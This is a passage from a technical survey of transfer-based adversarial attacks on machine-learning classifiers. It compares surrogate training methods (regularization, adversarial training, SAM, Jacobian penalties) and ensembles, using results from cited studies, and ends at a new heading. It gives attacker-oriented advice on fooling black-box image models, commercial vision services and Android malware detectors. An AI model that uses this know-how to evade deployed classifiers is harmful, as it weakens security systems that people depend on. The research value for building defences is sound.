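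A more basic flaw is that V depends on the scale of the surrogate's output. Multiplying every score by a constant c multiplies V by c² but leaves the direction of the attack unchanged. Demontis and colleagues recommend comparing models only within one learning algorithm, but even there stronger regularization usually shrinks the scores. Some of the fall in V may therefore come from smaller scores rather than greater stability.

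Suppose a linear surrogate has no bias term, and retraining it produces one of two weight vectors with equal probability. The input is (1, 0.5), and its true label is +1. In the table, D is the variance of the gradient's direction, defined below.

| Possible weights | Losses at the input | V | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) or (4, 3) | −5 or −5.5 | 0.0625 | 0.02 |
| (6, 8) or (8, 6) | −10 or −11 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
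| (3, 4) or (6, 8) | −5 or −10 | 6.25 | 0 |
| (3, 4) or (5, 0) | −5 or −5 | 0 | 0.20 |

The weights in the second row are twice those in the first, which makes V four times as large but doesn't change the attack under an ℓ₂ budget. V is by far the largest in the third row, even though both surrogates there give the same attack. In the fourth row, V = 0 because the two losses happen to agree at this input, but the attack directions are 53 degrees apart. Anyone who chose the surrogate with the lowest V would pick the one in the fourth row, whose attack depends most on the training sample.

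### Measuring the variance of the gradient's direction

A cleaner measure would ignore the length of the gradient. Let u be the surrogate's input gradient scaled to length 1, and let u′ be the same quantity for a surrogate retrained independently on another sample. Then

D = E[‖u − E[u]‖²] = 1 − E[u·u′].

D is 0 when every retrained surrogate has the same gradient direction, and 1 when the directions are unrelated on average. To estimate it, the attacker trains several copies of the surrogate on separate samples, averages the cosine between gradients over all pairs of copies, and subtracts the result from 1. This takes no more training than estimating V and doesn't require the target. For an ℓ∞ or ℓ₁ budget, u should be the direction the attack takes under that norm.

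Demontis and colleagues did not propose this measure, but their results allow a test of it. They reported R for pairs in which surrogate and target had the same settings and separate training data, and 1 − R for such a pair is an estimate of D. On the digits:

| Surrogate | D, complex → simple | Mean R with the ten targets | Mean transfer rate, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.86 → 0.12 | 0.25 → 0.60 | 22% → 69% |
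| Logistic regression | 0.75 → 0.49 | 0.33 → 0.46 | 31% → 51% |
| Ridge | 0.82 → 0.53 | 0.21 → 0.38 | 21% → 43% |
| RBF SVM | 0.33 → 0.13 | 0.50 → 0.59 | 57% → 68% |
| Neural network | 0.35 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.57 | 56% → 66% |

Ranking the ten surrogates from lowest to highest D matches their order by transfer rate, except that the two worst, at 22% and 21%, are swapped. So D can be used here to compare surrogates across learning algorithms, which V was not designed to do.

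On the apps, D again predicts which surrogate is better within each algorithm, but not across algorithms. Complex ridge and complex logistic regression both have D = 0.47, yet with 30 added features their mean transfer rates were 25% and 53%. The gradients of complex ridge aligned fairly well with those of other ridge models, but their cosine with every other kind of target was at most 0.12. A surrogate can therefore be stable even when its gradients align only with those of its own kind of model. D is useful for discarding unstable surrogates, but the attacker still needs to test the rest on stand-in targets of other kinds.

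For neural networks, the retrained copies should also start from different random weights. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates with the same architecture, training data and attack settings but different initial weights, and found noticeable differences in how well their attacks transferred. The definition of V averages only over training sets and does not explicitly account for initial weights.

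### Poisoning calls for a different surrogate

Demontis and colleagues also studied poisoning, in which the attacker adds points to the target's training data to raise its errors after training. The best surrogates for poisoning usually matched the target's complexity. When a fifth of the training points were poisoned, attacks built on a complex linear SVM raised another complex SVM's error on the digits from 4% to 29%, while those built on a simple one raised it only to 10%. Against a simple linear SVM, the simple surrogate produced an error of 9% and the complex one 6%. Among the SVM surrogates, higher V went with better transfer. Demontis and colleagues explain that the loss a poisoner maximizes is fairly stable for most classifiers, so alignment matters more than variability. Whether an attacker should regularize a surrogate strongly therefore depends on the attack's goal.

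### Fewer layers are not the same as stronger regularization

Mao and colleagues dispute the claim that simpler surrogates are better. They measured complexity by network size and used ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers as surrogates against the commercial services. In object recognition, depth made no detectable difference on average. In gender classification, attacks built on the 50-layer network succeeded about 2 percentage points less often than those built on the 18-layer network. They concluded that the best surrogate may have an intermediate depth.

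This is good evidence against choosing the smallest available network, but weak evidence about the effect of regularizing a network of a given size. Mao and colleagues also left out V because it required too much computation for such large surrogates. *NetGuise* (2026), which describes a method for disguising network traffic, has the same limitation. Its attacks transferred better from the higher-capacity of two surrogates, but the two had different architectures, so capacity may not have been the cause.

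## The balance between smoothness and alignment in neural-network surrogates

Among SVMs, linear classifiers and small networks, the more strongly regularized model was usually the better surrogate. With large image networks, however, a little adversarial training improves a surrogate considerably, but more of it undoes part or all of the improvement. This is probably because adversarial training smooths the surrogate's loss but also turns its gradients away from those of ordinary networks.

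### Surrogates trained to resist very small attacks

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) built attacks on several versions of one ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50. The versions differed only in their training budget, the maximum ℓ₂ length of the input changes that each was adversarially trained to resist.

The attacks were targeted, meaning the target model had to give one particular wrong label, which is much harder to achieve than any mistake. Springer and colleagues took 1,000 photographs, each from a different class, and assigned each a random wrong label. The attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and ran for 300 steps. To improve transfer, it randomly transformed the image at each step, blurred the gradient and used momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps.

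The table gives the average success rate against eight convolutional networks and the success rates against two transformers, ViT and CLIP. Most of the attacks maximized the logit, the surrogate's raw score for the chosen label. The attacks in the last column used the cross-entropy instead.

| Training budget of the surrogate | Convolutional networks | ViT | CLIP | Convolutional networks, cross-entropy |
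|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 43% | 4% | 0.4% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 33% | 11% | 54% |
| 1 | 57% | 36% | 27% | 61% |

A training budget of 0.1 is tiny compared with the attacks later built on the surrogate. On images of this size, a change of 16/255 to every value has an ℓ₂ length of about 24, more than 200 times the budget. A budget of 0.1 was still roughly the best setting for the logit attack against convolutional networks, and success kept falling as the budget rose above 1.

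The best training budget for the surrogate depends on the target network and the attack's loss, though. Both transformers were easier to fool from the surrogate with a training budget of 1. The same was true of six of the eight convolutional networks when the attack used the cross-entropy, possibly because this loss hardly changes once the surrogate assigns a high probability to the chosen label, and a less robust surrogate reaches that point sooner.

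Springer and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to the patterns that networks use to classify images. Ordinary networks rely partly on patterns that small changes to an image can create or destroy. A slightly robust network still uses many of these patterns, but a highly robust one uses none of them, so an attack built on it doesn't change them. This explanation also fits the results for robust targets. Attacks built on ordinary surrogates failed against networks with a training budget of 3, and success rose as the surrogate became more robust.

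### What adversarial training does to smoothness and alignment

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found the same rise and fall for untargeted attacks and traced it to two properties of the surrogate. They trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They repeated each setting with three random seeds.

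They measured alignment by averaging R over inputs, and smoothness by averaging σ, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input). σ is the rate at which the gradient changes in the direction where the loss curves upwards most, so a smaller average means a smoother model. They also used both properties in a lower bound on the probability of transfer, which they adapted from *TRS*.

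Adversarial training lowers σ because it penalizes any rise in the loss near a training image. If the loss is at a local minimum at x, the gradient there is zero, and for a small training budget r,

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r of [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)] ≈ ½σr².

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues kept the first-order term, which is zero here, and so derived a penalty on gradient size instead. In general, both terms matter. With r = 0.1 and σ = 2, the curvature contributes up to 0.01. A gradient of length 1 would contribute 0.1, but one of length 0.01 only 0.001. The assumption of a local minimum is reasonable for images the network has learned to classify with confidence, and nearly all of the CIFAR-10 surrogates classified every training image correctly.

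Zhang and colleagues measured both properties at different training budgets. As the budget grew, σ fell steeply and then levelled off, while R declined gradually throughout. At small budgets, the surrogate therefore becomes much smoother while losing little alignment. Once it is very smooth, further training mostly reduces alignment.

A simple example shows why smoothness can be worth some alignment, and why this depends on the attacker's budget. Let the target be linear with S = 1. A rough surrogate starts with R = 0.5, but after the attack has moved a distance of 1, the surrogate's gradient turns and the cosine drops to 0.1. A smooth surrogate has a cosine of 0.3 all the way. These are the rises in the target's loss:

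| Distance moved | Rough surrogate | Smooth surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

R at the original input favours the rough surrogate, but it is the better choice only for distances below 2.

### Other ways to train a smooth surrogate

Zhang and colleagues compared adversarial training with four penalties that also make a surrogate smoother but don't alter the training images.

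An input-gradient penalty, the same kind that defenders use, keeps the gradient of the loss small. A Jacobian penalty keeps the matrix J small, where J contains the gradients of the network's raw class scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is Jᵀ(p − y), where p holds the predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. A network can make the loss gradient small just by being confident, since p − y is then close to zero, but this does not lower the Jacobian penalty.

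The other two methods work on the weights. One penalizes the squared length of the training loss's gradient with respect to the weights. The other, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low training loss. At each training step, it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the training loss L with respect to the weights w.
2. Move a fixed distance ρ along this gradient, to nearby weights where the loss is higher.
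3. Compute the gradient again at those weights.
4. Return to w and use the second gradient to update it.

SAM is designed to minimize the largest value of the loss L within a distance ρ of the weights w. It controls how the loss responds to changes in the weights, and any effect on the input gradient is indirect.

The table shows how often untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against two targets at two ℓ∞ budgets. All surrogates were ResNet-18s, and the last column gives their accuracy on unattacked test images. Mixup, in the last row, trains the network on blends of two images with blended labels.

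| Training of the surrogate | VGG16, 4/255 | VGG16, 8/255 | DenseNet121, 4/255 | DenseNet121, 8/255 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.3% | 71.4% | 70.7% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Adversarial training | 50.3% | 82.7% | 65.3% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 55.6% | 93.2% | 63.7% | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Jacobian penalty | 65.8% | 91.3% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 94.5% |
| Weight-gradient penalty | 52.5% | 87.1% | 62.8% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
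| SAM | 64.3% | 94.1% | 88.5% | 99.6% | 95.2% |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 58.2% | 95.5% | 65.4% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 70.1% | 96.6% | 91.5% | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| Mixup, strongest setting | 15.5% | 27.6% | 22.8% | 40.7% | 96.1% |

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the input-gradient penalty raised success against VGG16 by 22 percentage points. Against DenseNet121, it lowered success from 70.7% to 63.7% at 4/255, a drop far larger than the variation between seeds, but raised success at 8/255. This matches the example above, where a smooth surrogate needs a large enough budget to make up for weaker alignment. It suggests that an attacker with a small budget should smooth the surrogate less or choose a method that also improves alignment.

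SAM is such a method. The standard surrogate had an average R of 0.14 with an ordinary VGG16. SAM raised this to 0.20, the Jacobian penalty to 0.19, and the two together to 0.22, while the input-gradient penalty left it at 0.14. But both input penalties made the surrogate much smoother than SAM did, so Zhang and colleagues combined SAM with each of them. The combination with the Jacobian penalty was the best surrogate in every column of the table, and it did not reduce accuracy.

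It is unclear why SAM improves alignment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network trained with SAM may stand in for an average over many possible networks, so an attack on it resembles an attack on all of them. They call this explanation speculative.

The choice of surrogate mattered more than adding momentum, a common improvement to the attack. Momentum raised the success of attacks built on a standard surrogate from about 71% to 76% against VGG16 at 8/255. Attacks built on a SAM surrogate reached 94% without momentum. Combining the two helps further, although SAM alone leaves little room for improvement.

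### Flat minima are not enough

The attacker seems to need more than a flat minimum, a region of weights where the training loss barely changes. The weight-gradient penalty favours flat minima, as SAM does, but it did much worse. On ImageNette at 8/255, it raised success against VGG16 from 29% to 33%, compared with 59% for SAM, and its results varied widely between seeds.

The smoothest surrogate is not always the best. On CIFAR-10, SAM did at least as well as the input-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons, even though the penalty gave smoother models. On ImageNette, the penalty did better in 11 of 12. Against MobileNetV2 at 8/255, for example, the penalty reached 65%, SAM 42% and the standard surrogate 18%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the advice of Demontis and colleagues to prefer the more strongly regularized surrogate. The advice still holds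 for choosing between regularized and ordinary training, since SAM and both input penalties beat the standard surrogate in most cases, but it fails as a way to rank different kinds of regularization.

### How well the two measures predict success

For each target and budget, Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate linear regression of success rate on smoothness and alignment, using surrogates trained by all of their methods. Together, the two measures explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in success rate. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and how often the attack fooled the surrogate itself raised this by at most five percentage points.

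The balance between the two measures shifted with the budget. Squaring the published correlation between R and success gives the share that alignment explains alone, which can be compared with the joint figure. For CIFAR-10:

| Target | Budget | Alignment alone | Alignment and smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4/255 | 85% | 92% |
| VGG16 | 16/255 | 67% | 89% |
| DenseNet121 | 4/255 | 77% | 88% |
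| DenseNet121 | 16/255 | 34% | 77% |

Smoothness adds little for small changes to the image and a great deal for large ones. This makes sense because R describes only the start of the attack's path. On ImageNette, the shift was weaker, and the correlation between R and success hardly changed when DenseNet121 was the target.

These percentages describe the surrogates used to fit the regressions and don't show how well the formula would predict a new one. Many of the surrogates also differ only in random seed or in the strength of one penalty, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated surrogates would. Some, such as those trained with strong Mixup, are so poor that almost any sensible measure would separate them from the rest.

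A ResNet-18 surrogate trained with Mixup had an average R of 0.16 with a VGG16 target trained the same way, four times the standard surrogate's 0.04. Yet its attacks succeeded only 54% of the time, compared with 69% for the standard surrogate, so an attacker relying on R alone would have chosen the worse of the two. Poor smoothness is a plausible reason, because Mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates rougher. A surrogate trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty reached 94% against the same kind of target.

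The eigenvalue σ is an imperfect guide to whether an attack will keep its direction. For a linear classifier with two classes, weights w and cross-entropy loss, σ equals p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability of the correct class. This can be large even though the gradient never changes direction, and it can be almost zero just because the classifier is very confident. In a ReLU network, σ captures this curvature of the cross-entropy within one linear piece but misses the jumps in the gradient between pieces. A more direct check would be the cosine between the surrogate's gradient at the original input and its gradient partway through the attack, which ignores the gradient's length and doesn't require access to the target.

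Zhang and colleagues link complexity, as Demontis and colleagues use the term, to smoothness, because a smoother loss should have fewer and wider peaks within the attacker's budget. This explanation is reasonable for neural networks but not for linear surrogates.

An attacker who can't measure R with the real target might instead measure it among surrogates trained by different methods, as Zhang and colleagues did. They justify this with the triangle inequality, which limits the angle between two gradients when both are close to a third. The limit is too loose to help at the values they found. A cosine of 0.2 is an angle of about 78 degrees, so two gradients that each have this cosine with a third could be up to 157 degrees apart. Their measurements with VGG16 as the target support the approach better, since SAM and the Jacobian penalty again gave the best alignment.

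### Why alignment falls

Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training harms alignment by changing the training data. Natural images are a small part of all possible images, and an attacked image can fall outside that part, especially when training uses a large perturbation budget. A surrogate trained on such images learns from a different distribution than an ordinary target does.

They tested this idea with four common forms of data augmentation, which also change what a network learns from. Besides Mixup, these were CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels; Cutout, which blanks out part of an image; and label smoothing, which moves some of the probability from the correct label to the others. All four lowered alignment on CIFAR-10, and stronger settings generally lowered it more. The three methods that alter the labels lowered it most. R with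 an ordinary VGG16 fell from 0.14 to 0.05 with label smoothing and to 0.04 with Mixup or CutMix, but only to 0.10 with Cutout.

This is good evidence that augmentation makes a surrogate worse, but it doesn't show that training on attacked images does so for the same reason. The input-gradient penalty doesn't change the training data, yet it affected alignment in much the same way as adversarial training with a very small training budget. Both left R at 0.14 with an ordinary VGG16 and raised it from 0.13 to between 0.17 and 0.18 with an adversarially trained one. So making a network less sensitive to small changes may be enough to turn its gradients towards those of robust models. That would fit Springer and colleagues' explanation that robust networks stop using fragile patterns.

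An attacker can't assume that the most accurate network is the best surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the strongest Mixup surrogate had the highest test accuracy in the table above and the lowest success rates. Heavy augmentation may also explain why vision transformers have a reputation as poor surrogates, since their training usually relies on it. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer ViT-B/16 at a budget of 16/255. The version trained from scratch with SAM was less accurate than the usual one (80.2% compared with 84.5%), but its average success rate against six convolutional networks was higher (61% compared with 39%). The usual version had also been pre-trained on a larger dataset, so the comparison can't separate the effects of SAM, augmentation and pre-training.

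### Commercial services

According to Zhang and colleagues, the study of commercial services by Mao and colleagues found no strong link between transfer and either adversarial training or augmentation. It also concluded that the properties of surrogates interact so chaotically that an attacker can only find a good one by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues ran their ImageNette surrogates against services from Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu, using the code of Mao and colleagues, and got clearer results. These are the untargeted success rates against Alibaba:

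| Training of the surrogate | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19% | 52% |
| Adversarial, training budget 1 | 35% | 83% |
| Adversarial, training budget 5 | 16% | 60% |
| Mixup | 12% | 34% |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 56% | 93% |

Strong adversarial training made the surrogate worse than the standard one at 8/255 but better at 16/255. Pooling results across training and attack budgets could therefore show little overall effect, even though adversarial training matters a lot in each case. The results for Baidu were similar but less pronounced. For Amazon's service, the choice of surrogate hardly mattered at 8/255, where every surrogate had a success rate between 8% and 11%. Trial and error is still useful for choosing how strongly to train, but the attacker can start from better candidates.

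### Recent studies of robust surrogates

Two recent studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about adversarially trained surrogates. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 ImageNet architectures on attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. They then built attacks with a budget of 16/255 on four small architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and tested these attacks on eight larger architectures. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower number means better transfer.

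| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78% | 64% |
| Ordinary | 33% | 48% |
| Adversarially trained | 27% | 13% |

The adversarially trained surrogate did better than the ordinary one in all 32 pairings with an adversarially trained target and in 27 of 32 with an ordinary target. Three of the five exceptions paired models from the same family, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. An attacker who knows the target's architecture may therefore do better with an ordinary surrogate from the same family.

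Awad and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an object, so an attack on one fools the others. They support this with maps of the pixels that mattered most to DenseNet networks. For the robust version, these pixels were concentrated on an ostrich's head, body and legs. A few such pictures illustrate the idea but can't show that this shared reliance causes attacks to transfer.

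Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum ran nine attacks on a large collection of public models in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). The defended models came from RobustBench, a benchmark for defences. The table shows the targets' average error rates, so a higher number means better transfer. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

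| Surrogates | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6% | 12% | 24% | 28% |
| Undefended | 77% | 15% | 57% | 30% |
| Defended | 27% | 21% | 32% | 33% |

Both studies found that robust surrogates work better against robust targets. Against ordinary targets, robust surrogates did slightly better for Awad and colleagues but far worse for Fenaux and colleagues.

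The size of the attack may explain much of this. Awad and colleagues used a budget eight times the one their surrogates had trained against. Fenaux and colleagues used the budgets at which RobustBench measures its models' robustness, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. An attack of that size may do little even to the surrogate, and it leaves little room for smoothness to make up for poor alignment.

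The robustness of the surrogates in the two studies is harder to compare. On an ImageNet picture, a training budget of 2/255 allows an ℓ₂ change of about 3, more than the training budgets of 0.1 and 1 used by Springer and colleagues. Budgets in different norms aren't directly comparable, but the surrogates of Awad and colleagues may well have been more robust than is best for transfer. Awad and colleagues used only one training budget, so their experiment can show that these surrogates beat ordinary ones at 16/255, but not whether less robust ones would have done even better.

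The results for the LGV attack in the study by Fenaux and colleagues are further evidence that strong robustness itself hurts transfer to ordinary targets. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking. Starting from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, it produced a 95% error rate on undefended targets, while none of the other eight attacks got above 33% with that surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues believe the extra training removes some of the surrogate's robustness.

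They also looked for a link between robustness and transfer among defended CIFAR-10 models. For each attack, they correlated the surrogate's accuracy under white-box attack with how often attacks crafted on it succeeded against the other defended models. The coefficients ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and they concluded that the surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor.

Each coefficient rests on only ten surrogates. At that sample size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.9 for a measured correlation of 0.5, and from −0.6 to 0.6 for a measured correlation of zero, so the test could have missed a strong relationship. It also left out ordinary surrogates and undefended targets, where Springer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found their largest effects. A correlation coefficient can also be zero when success rises and then falls. The result is a reason not to choose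 the most robust model on a leaderboard as a surrogate, but it doesn't contradict the advantage of slight robustness.

When the attacker doesn't know whether the target is defended, the choice comes down to probabilities. With VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks, Fenaux and colleagues measured these error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 86% | 16% |
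| Defended | 30% | 29% |

If q is the probability that the target is undefended, the undefended surrogate causes more errors on average when

86q + 16(1 − q) > 30q + 29(1 − q),

which holds for q above about 0.19. On ImageNet, the threshold is about 0.22. An attacker should therefore use the defended surrogate only when fairly sure that the target is defended too. Fenaux and colleagues didn't offer the attacker a slightly robust surrogate or one trained with SAM, either of which might have done well enough against both kinds of target to change the choice.

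## Why attacking several surrogates at once transfers better

An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate will suit the target can look for one change that fools several. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* tried this in 2016 with five ImageNet networks. Averaging over the surrogates helps because their individual errors partly cancel, while whatever they share with the target remains. It helps much less when the surrogates make the same errors.

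### The alignment of an average

Take the earlier target with weights (3, 4). A surrogate with weights (1, 0) has R = 0.6, and one with weights (0, 1) has R = 0.8. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and its alignment with the target is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4) / (0.707 × 5) = 0.99.

For an input at distance 1 from the target's boundary, the attacker needs a budget of about 1.67 with the surrogate (1, 0), 1.25 with (0, 1) and 1.01 with their average.

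The same calculation works for any number of surrogates. Scale each of k surrogate gradients to length 1, and let R̄ be their mean alignment with the target and c the mean cosine between pairs of surrogates. The average gradient then has a component of R̄ along the target's gradient and a total length of √((1 + (k − 1)c)/k), so its alignment is

R_k = R̄ √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)).

In the example, R̄ = 0.7, c = 0 and k = 2, which gives 0.7 × √2 = 0.99. Since c is at most 1, the average's alignment with the target is at least R̄, the surrogates' mean alignment, provided R̄ is positive. The average can still be less well aligned than the best surrogate. If the target's weights were (6, 1), the surrogate (1, 0) would have R = 0.99, and averaging it with (0, 1) would lower that to 0.81.

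### Averaging gradients, losses or scores

Averaging the surrogates' losses is the same as averaging their gradients, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The attack in the 2016 paper averaged the predicted probabilities instead, and later attacks have also averaged the raw class scores. Averaging losses and averaging scores give the same attack with the loss −y f(x), but can give very different attacks with cross-entropy.

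Suppose the surrogate (1, 0) gives the correct class a score of 5, and (0, 1) gives it a score of 0. The cross-entropy loss multiplies each surrogate's gradient by 1/(1 + exp(y f(x))), which is 0.0067 for the confident surrogate and 0.5 for the other. The confident surrogate therefore contributes almost nothing to the gradient of the averaged loss, and the alignment drops from 0.99 to 0.81. If the attacker averages the scores before computing the loss, both surrogates contribute equally and the alignment stays at 0.99.

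Neither method corrects for scale. A surrogate with weights (10, 0) makes the same decisions as one with weights (1, 0), but its gradient dominates when averaged with that of a surrogate with weights (0, 1), which lowers the alignment to 0.68. Scaling every gradient to the same length before averaging avoids this.

### What the average cannot remove

A simple model shows how the gains level off. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part that all models share and some noise of its own. The shared part and the noise have the same length, and each model's noise is perpendicular to the shared part and to every other model's noise. Any two models then have a cosine of 0.5. Averaging k surrogates leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the noise to 1/√k of its length, so

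R_k = 1 / √(2(1 + 1/k)).

However many surrogates the attacker averages, R can't exceed 1/√2, or 0.71, because the target has noise of its own that no surrogate contains.

The model fails if the surrogates' errors are correlated. Suppose the noise of any two surrogates has a cosine of 0.5, but is still perpendicular to the target's noise:

| Number of surrogates | R, independent errors | R, correlated errors |
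|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Attacking an unlimited number of the correlated surrogates at once works only as well as attacking two independent ones. The attacker can't detect this by comparing the surrogates with each other, because a high cosine similarity between their gradients may come from a component they share with the target or from errors they share among themselves.

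For example, two complex ridge classifiers trained on separate data in the Android experiment had a cosine of 0.53 with each other, but their cosine with any other kind of target was at most 0.12. By the formula above, averaging any number of such classifiers would raise the 0.12 to at most 0.12/√0.53, or about 0.16. The attacker would gain more by adding a surrogate trained with a different learning algorithm.

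Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, compared surrogates from one family of image networks with a mixed set. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten steps with momentum and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. Each set had four networks, and the mixed set took one from each family. These are the mean success rates on six targets outside all the families, two vision transformers and four defended models:

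| Surrogates | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Four VGGs | 55% |
| Four ResNets | 66% |
| Four DPNs | 67% |
| Four DenseNets | 70% |
| One of each | 72% |

The mixed set did better than four DenseNets even though three of its members came from families that did worse. It beat the best family by only 2 points, but an attacker who can't tell in advance which family is best would gain about 7 points by using the mixed set instead of an average choice of family.

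### From four surrogates to sixty-four

Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker with 20 surrogates, all convolutional networks. Using all 20 at every step takes about five times as much computation as using four. To reduce computation, they drew four of the 20 at random for each step. Over ten steps, this uses about 18 different networks on average.

| Target | The same 4 | 4 drawn at each step | All 20 |
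|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2-152 | 91.2% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| ViT-base | 54.7% | 77.3% | 85.5% |
| Swin-base | 52.0% | 78.6% | 87.4% |
| Randomized smoothing, a defence | 59.6% | 76.4% | 82.9% |
| Mean over eight targets | 72.6% | 88.4% | 93.2% |

Drawing new surrogates at each step works nearly as well as using all 20 because the total change is the sum of the steps, so noise from different networks can cancel across steps as well as within one. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to gradients that vary more from one step to the next, but the cosine they cite fell only from 0.0023 to 0.0022, too little to explain much.

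When the pool grew from 4 to 40 surrogates, with four used per step, success rose quickly up to about 20 surrogates and more slowly after that. Part of the slowdown occurs because a success rate can't exceed 100%. With all 20 surrogates, the momentum attack's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 6.8%. For PGN, a stronger attack that looks for flat regions of the loss, it fell from 7.1% to 2.4%. The momentum attack gained 21 points and PGN only 5, but the extra surrogates removed about 75% of the momentum attack's failures and 66% of PGN's.

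Surrogate gradients suggest that alignment could keep improving well beyond 20 surrogates. Yang and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.0055 between the gradients of pairs of surrogates in a set of four. If the target's gradient had the same cosine with each surrogate's, the formula would give R = 0.011 with four surrogates, 0.023 with 20 and 0.038 with 64. The improvement would slow noticeably only as k approached 1/0.0055, or about 180. This is a rough calculation, because real surrogates share errors and R changes during an attack.

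Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, did go as far as 64 surrogates. (They are not the Liu and Chen of the 2016 paper.) Their 64 networks included transformers and many kinds of convolutional network. They ran targeted attacks on 100 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using five target labels and seven other networks as targets. The success rate followed

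success rate = α log k + C,

where α and C depend on the target and on the attack. Under this rule, going from 32 surrogates to 64 adds as many percentage points as going from one to two, so each further gain costs twice as many networks as the last. The rule can't hold indefinitely, again because of the limit of 100%. In untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2/255 to keep success from reaching that limit too soon.

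Liu and colleagues also derived a result for surrogates drawn independently from the same population of models as the target. As the number of surrogates, k, grows, the attack approaches the one that would do best on average over that population, and the gap in average loss shrinks in proportion to 1/k. In the noise model, R likewise falls short of its maximum by about 0.35/k when k is large. But the logarithmic rule doesn't follow from this result. They acknowledge that their networks were all trained on ImageNet and so aren't independent draws, and they treat the theory only as a sign that the attack converges.

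### Surrogates that pull in different directions

Plain averaging may work less well with many surrogates. Liu and colleagues found that as they added networks, the average gradient shrank towards zero and the momentum attack stalled. They call this gradient conflict and recommend methods that align the surrogates' gradients.

A short average gradient shouldn't matter by itself, because the momentum attack rescales each gradient and then uses only the signs of its components. An average made up mostly of noise would be a more serious problem. Plain averaging doesn't always stall, since Yang and colleagues' momentum attack reached 93.2% with 20 surrogates. Their attacks were easier, however, because they were untargeted and had twice the budget. Liu and colleagues also found that the momentum attack improved with more surrogates, though less than the methods they recommend did.

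One of those methods is the common weakness attack, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024). In a targeted attack, the attacker minimizes the loss for the chosen wrong label. As Liu and colleagues describe the method, it approximates the average loss near the surrogates' minima by

(1/k) Σ [ℓᵢ(pᵢ) + ½ (x − pᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ (x − pᵢ)],

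where pᵢ is the minimum of surrogate i closest to the attacked input x, and Hᵢ is the Hessian there. The attacker can lower the second term by finding a flat region, where Hᵢ is small, or a region where the surrogates' minima lie close together. Flatness helps because the target's minimum will be somewhere else. If that minimum is a distance of 1 away and the curvature is 1, the target's loss is 0.5 above its lowest value. With a curvature of 0.1, it is only 0.05 above.

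Yang and colleagues tested the method with four surrogates. Adding it to the momentum attack raised mean success only from 72.6% to 73.2%. Success against the two convolutional targets rose by about 4 to 5 points, but success against Swin fell by 4. All the surrogates were convolutional, so the method may have favoured weaknesses that convolutional networks share with each other but not with transformers such as Swin. Adding it to an attack that blurs the gradient lowered mean success from 79.0% to 65.1%. Yang and colleagues used the method's default settings and were comparing it with a competing method of their own, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Even so, using more networks improved transfer more reliably than combining four in a more elaborate way.

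### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

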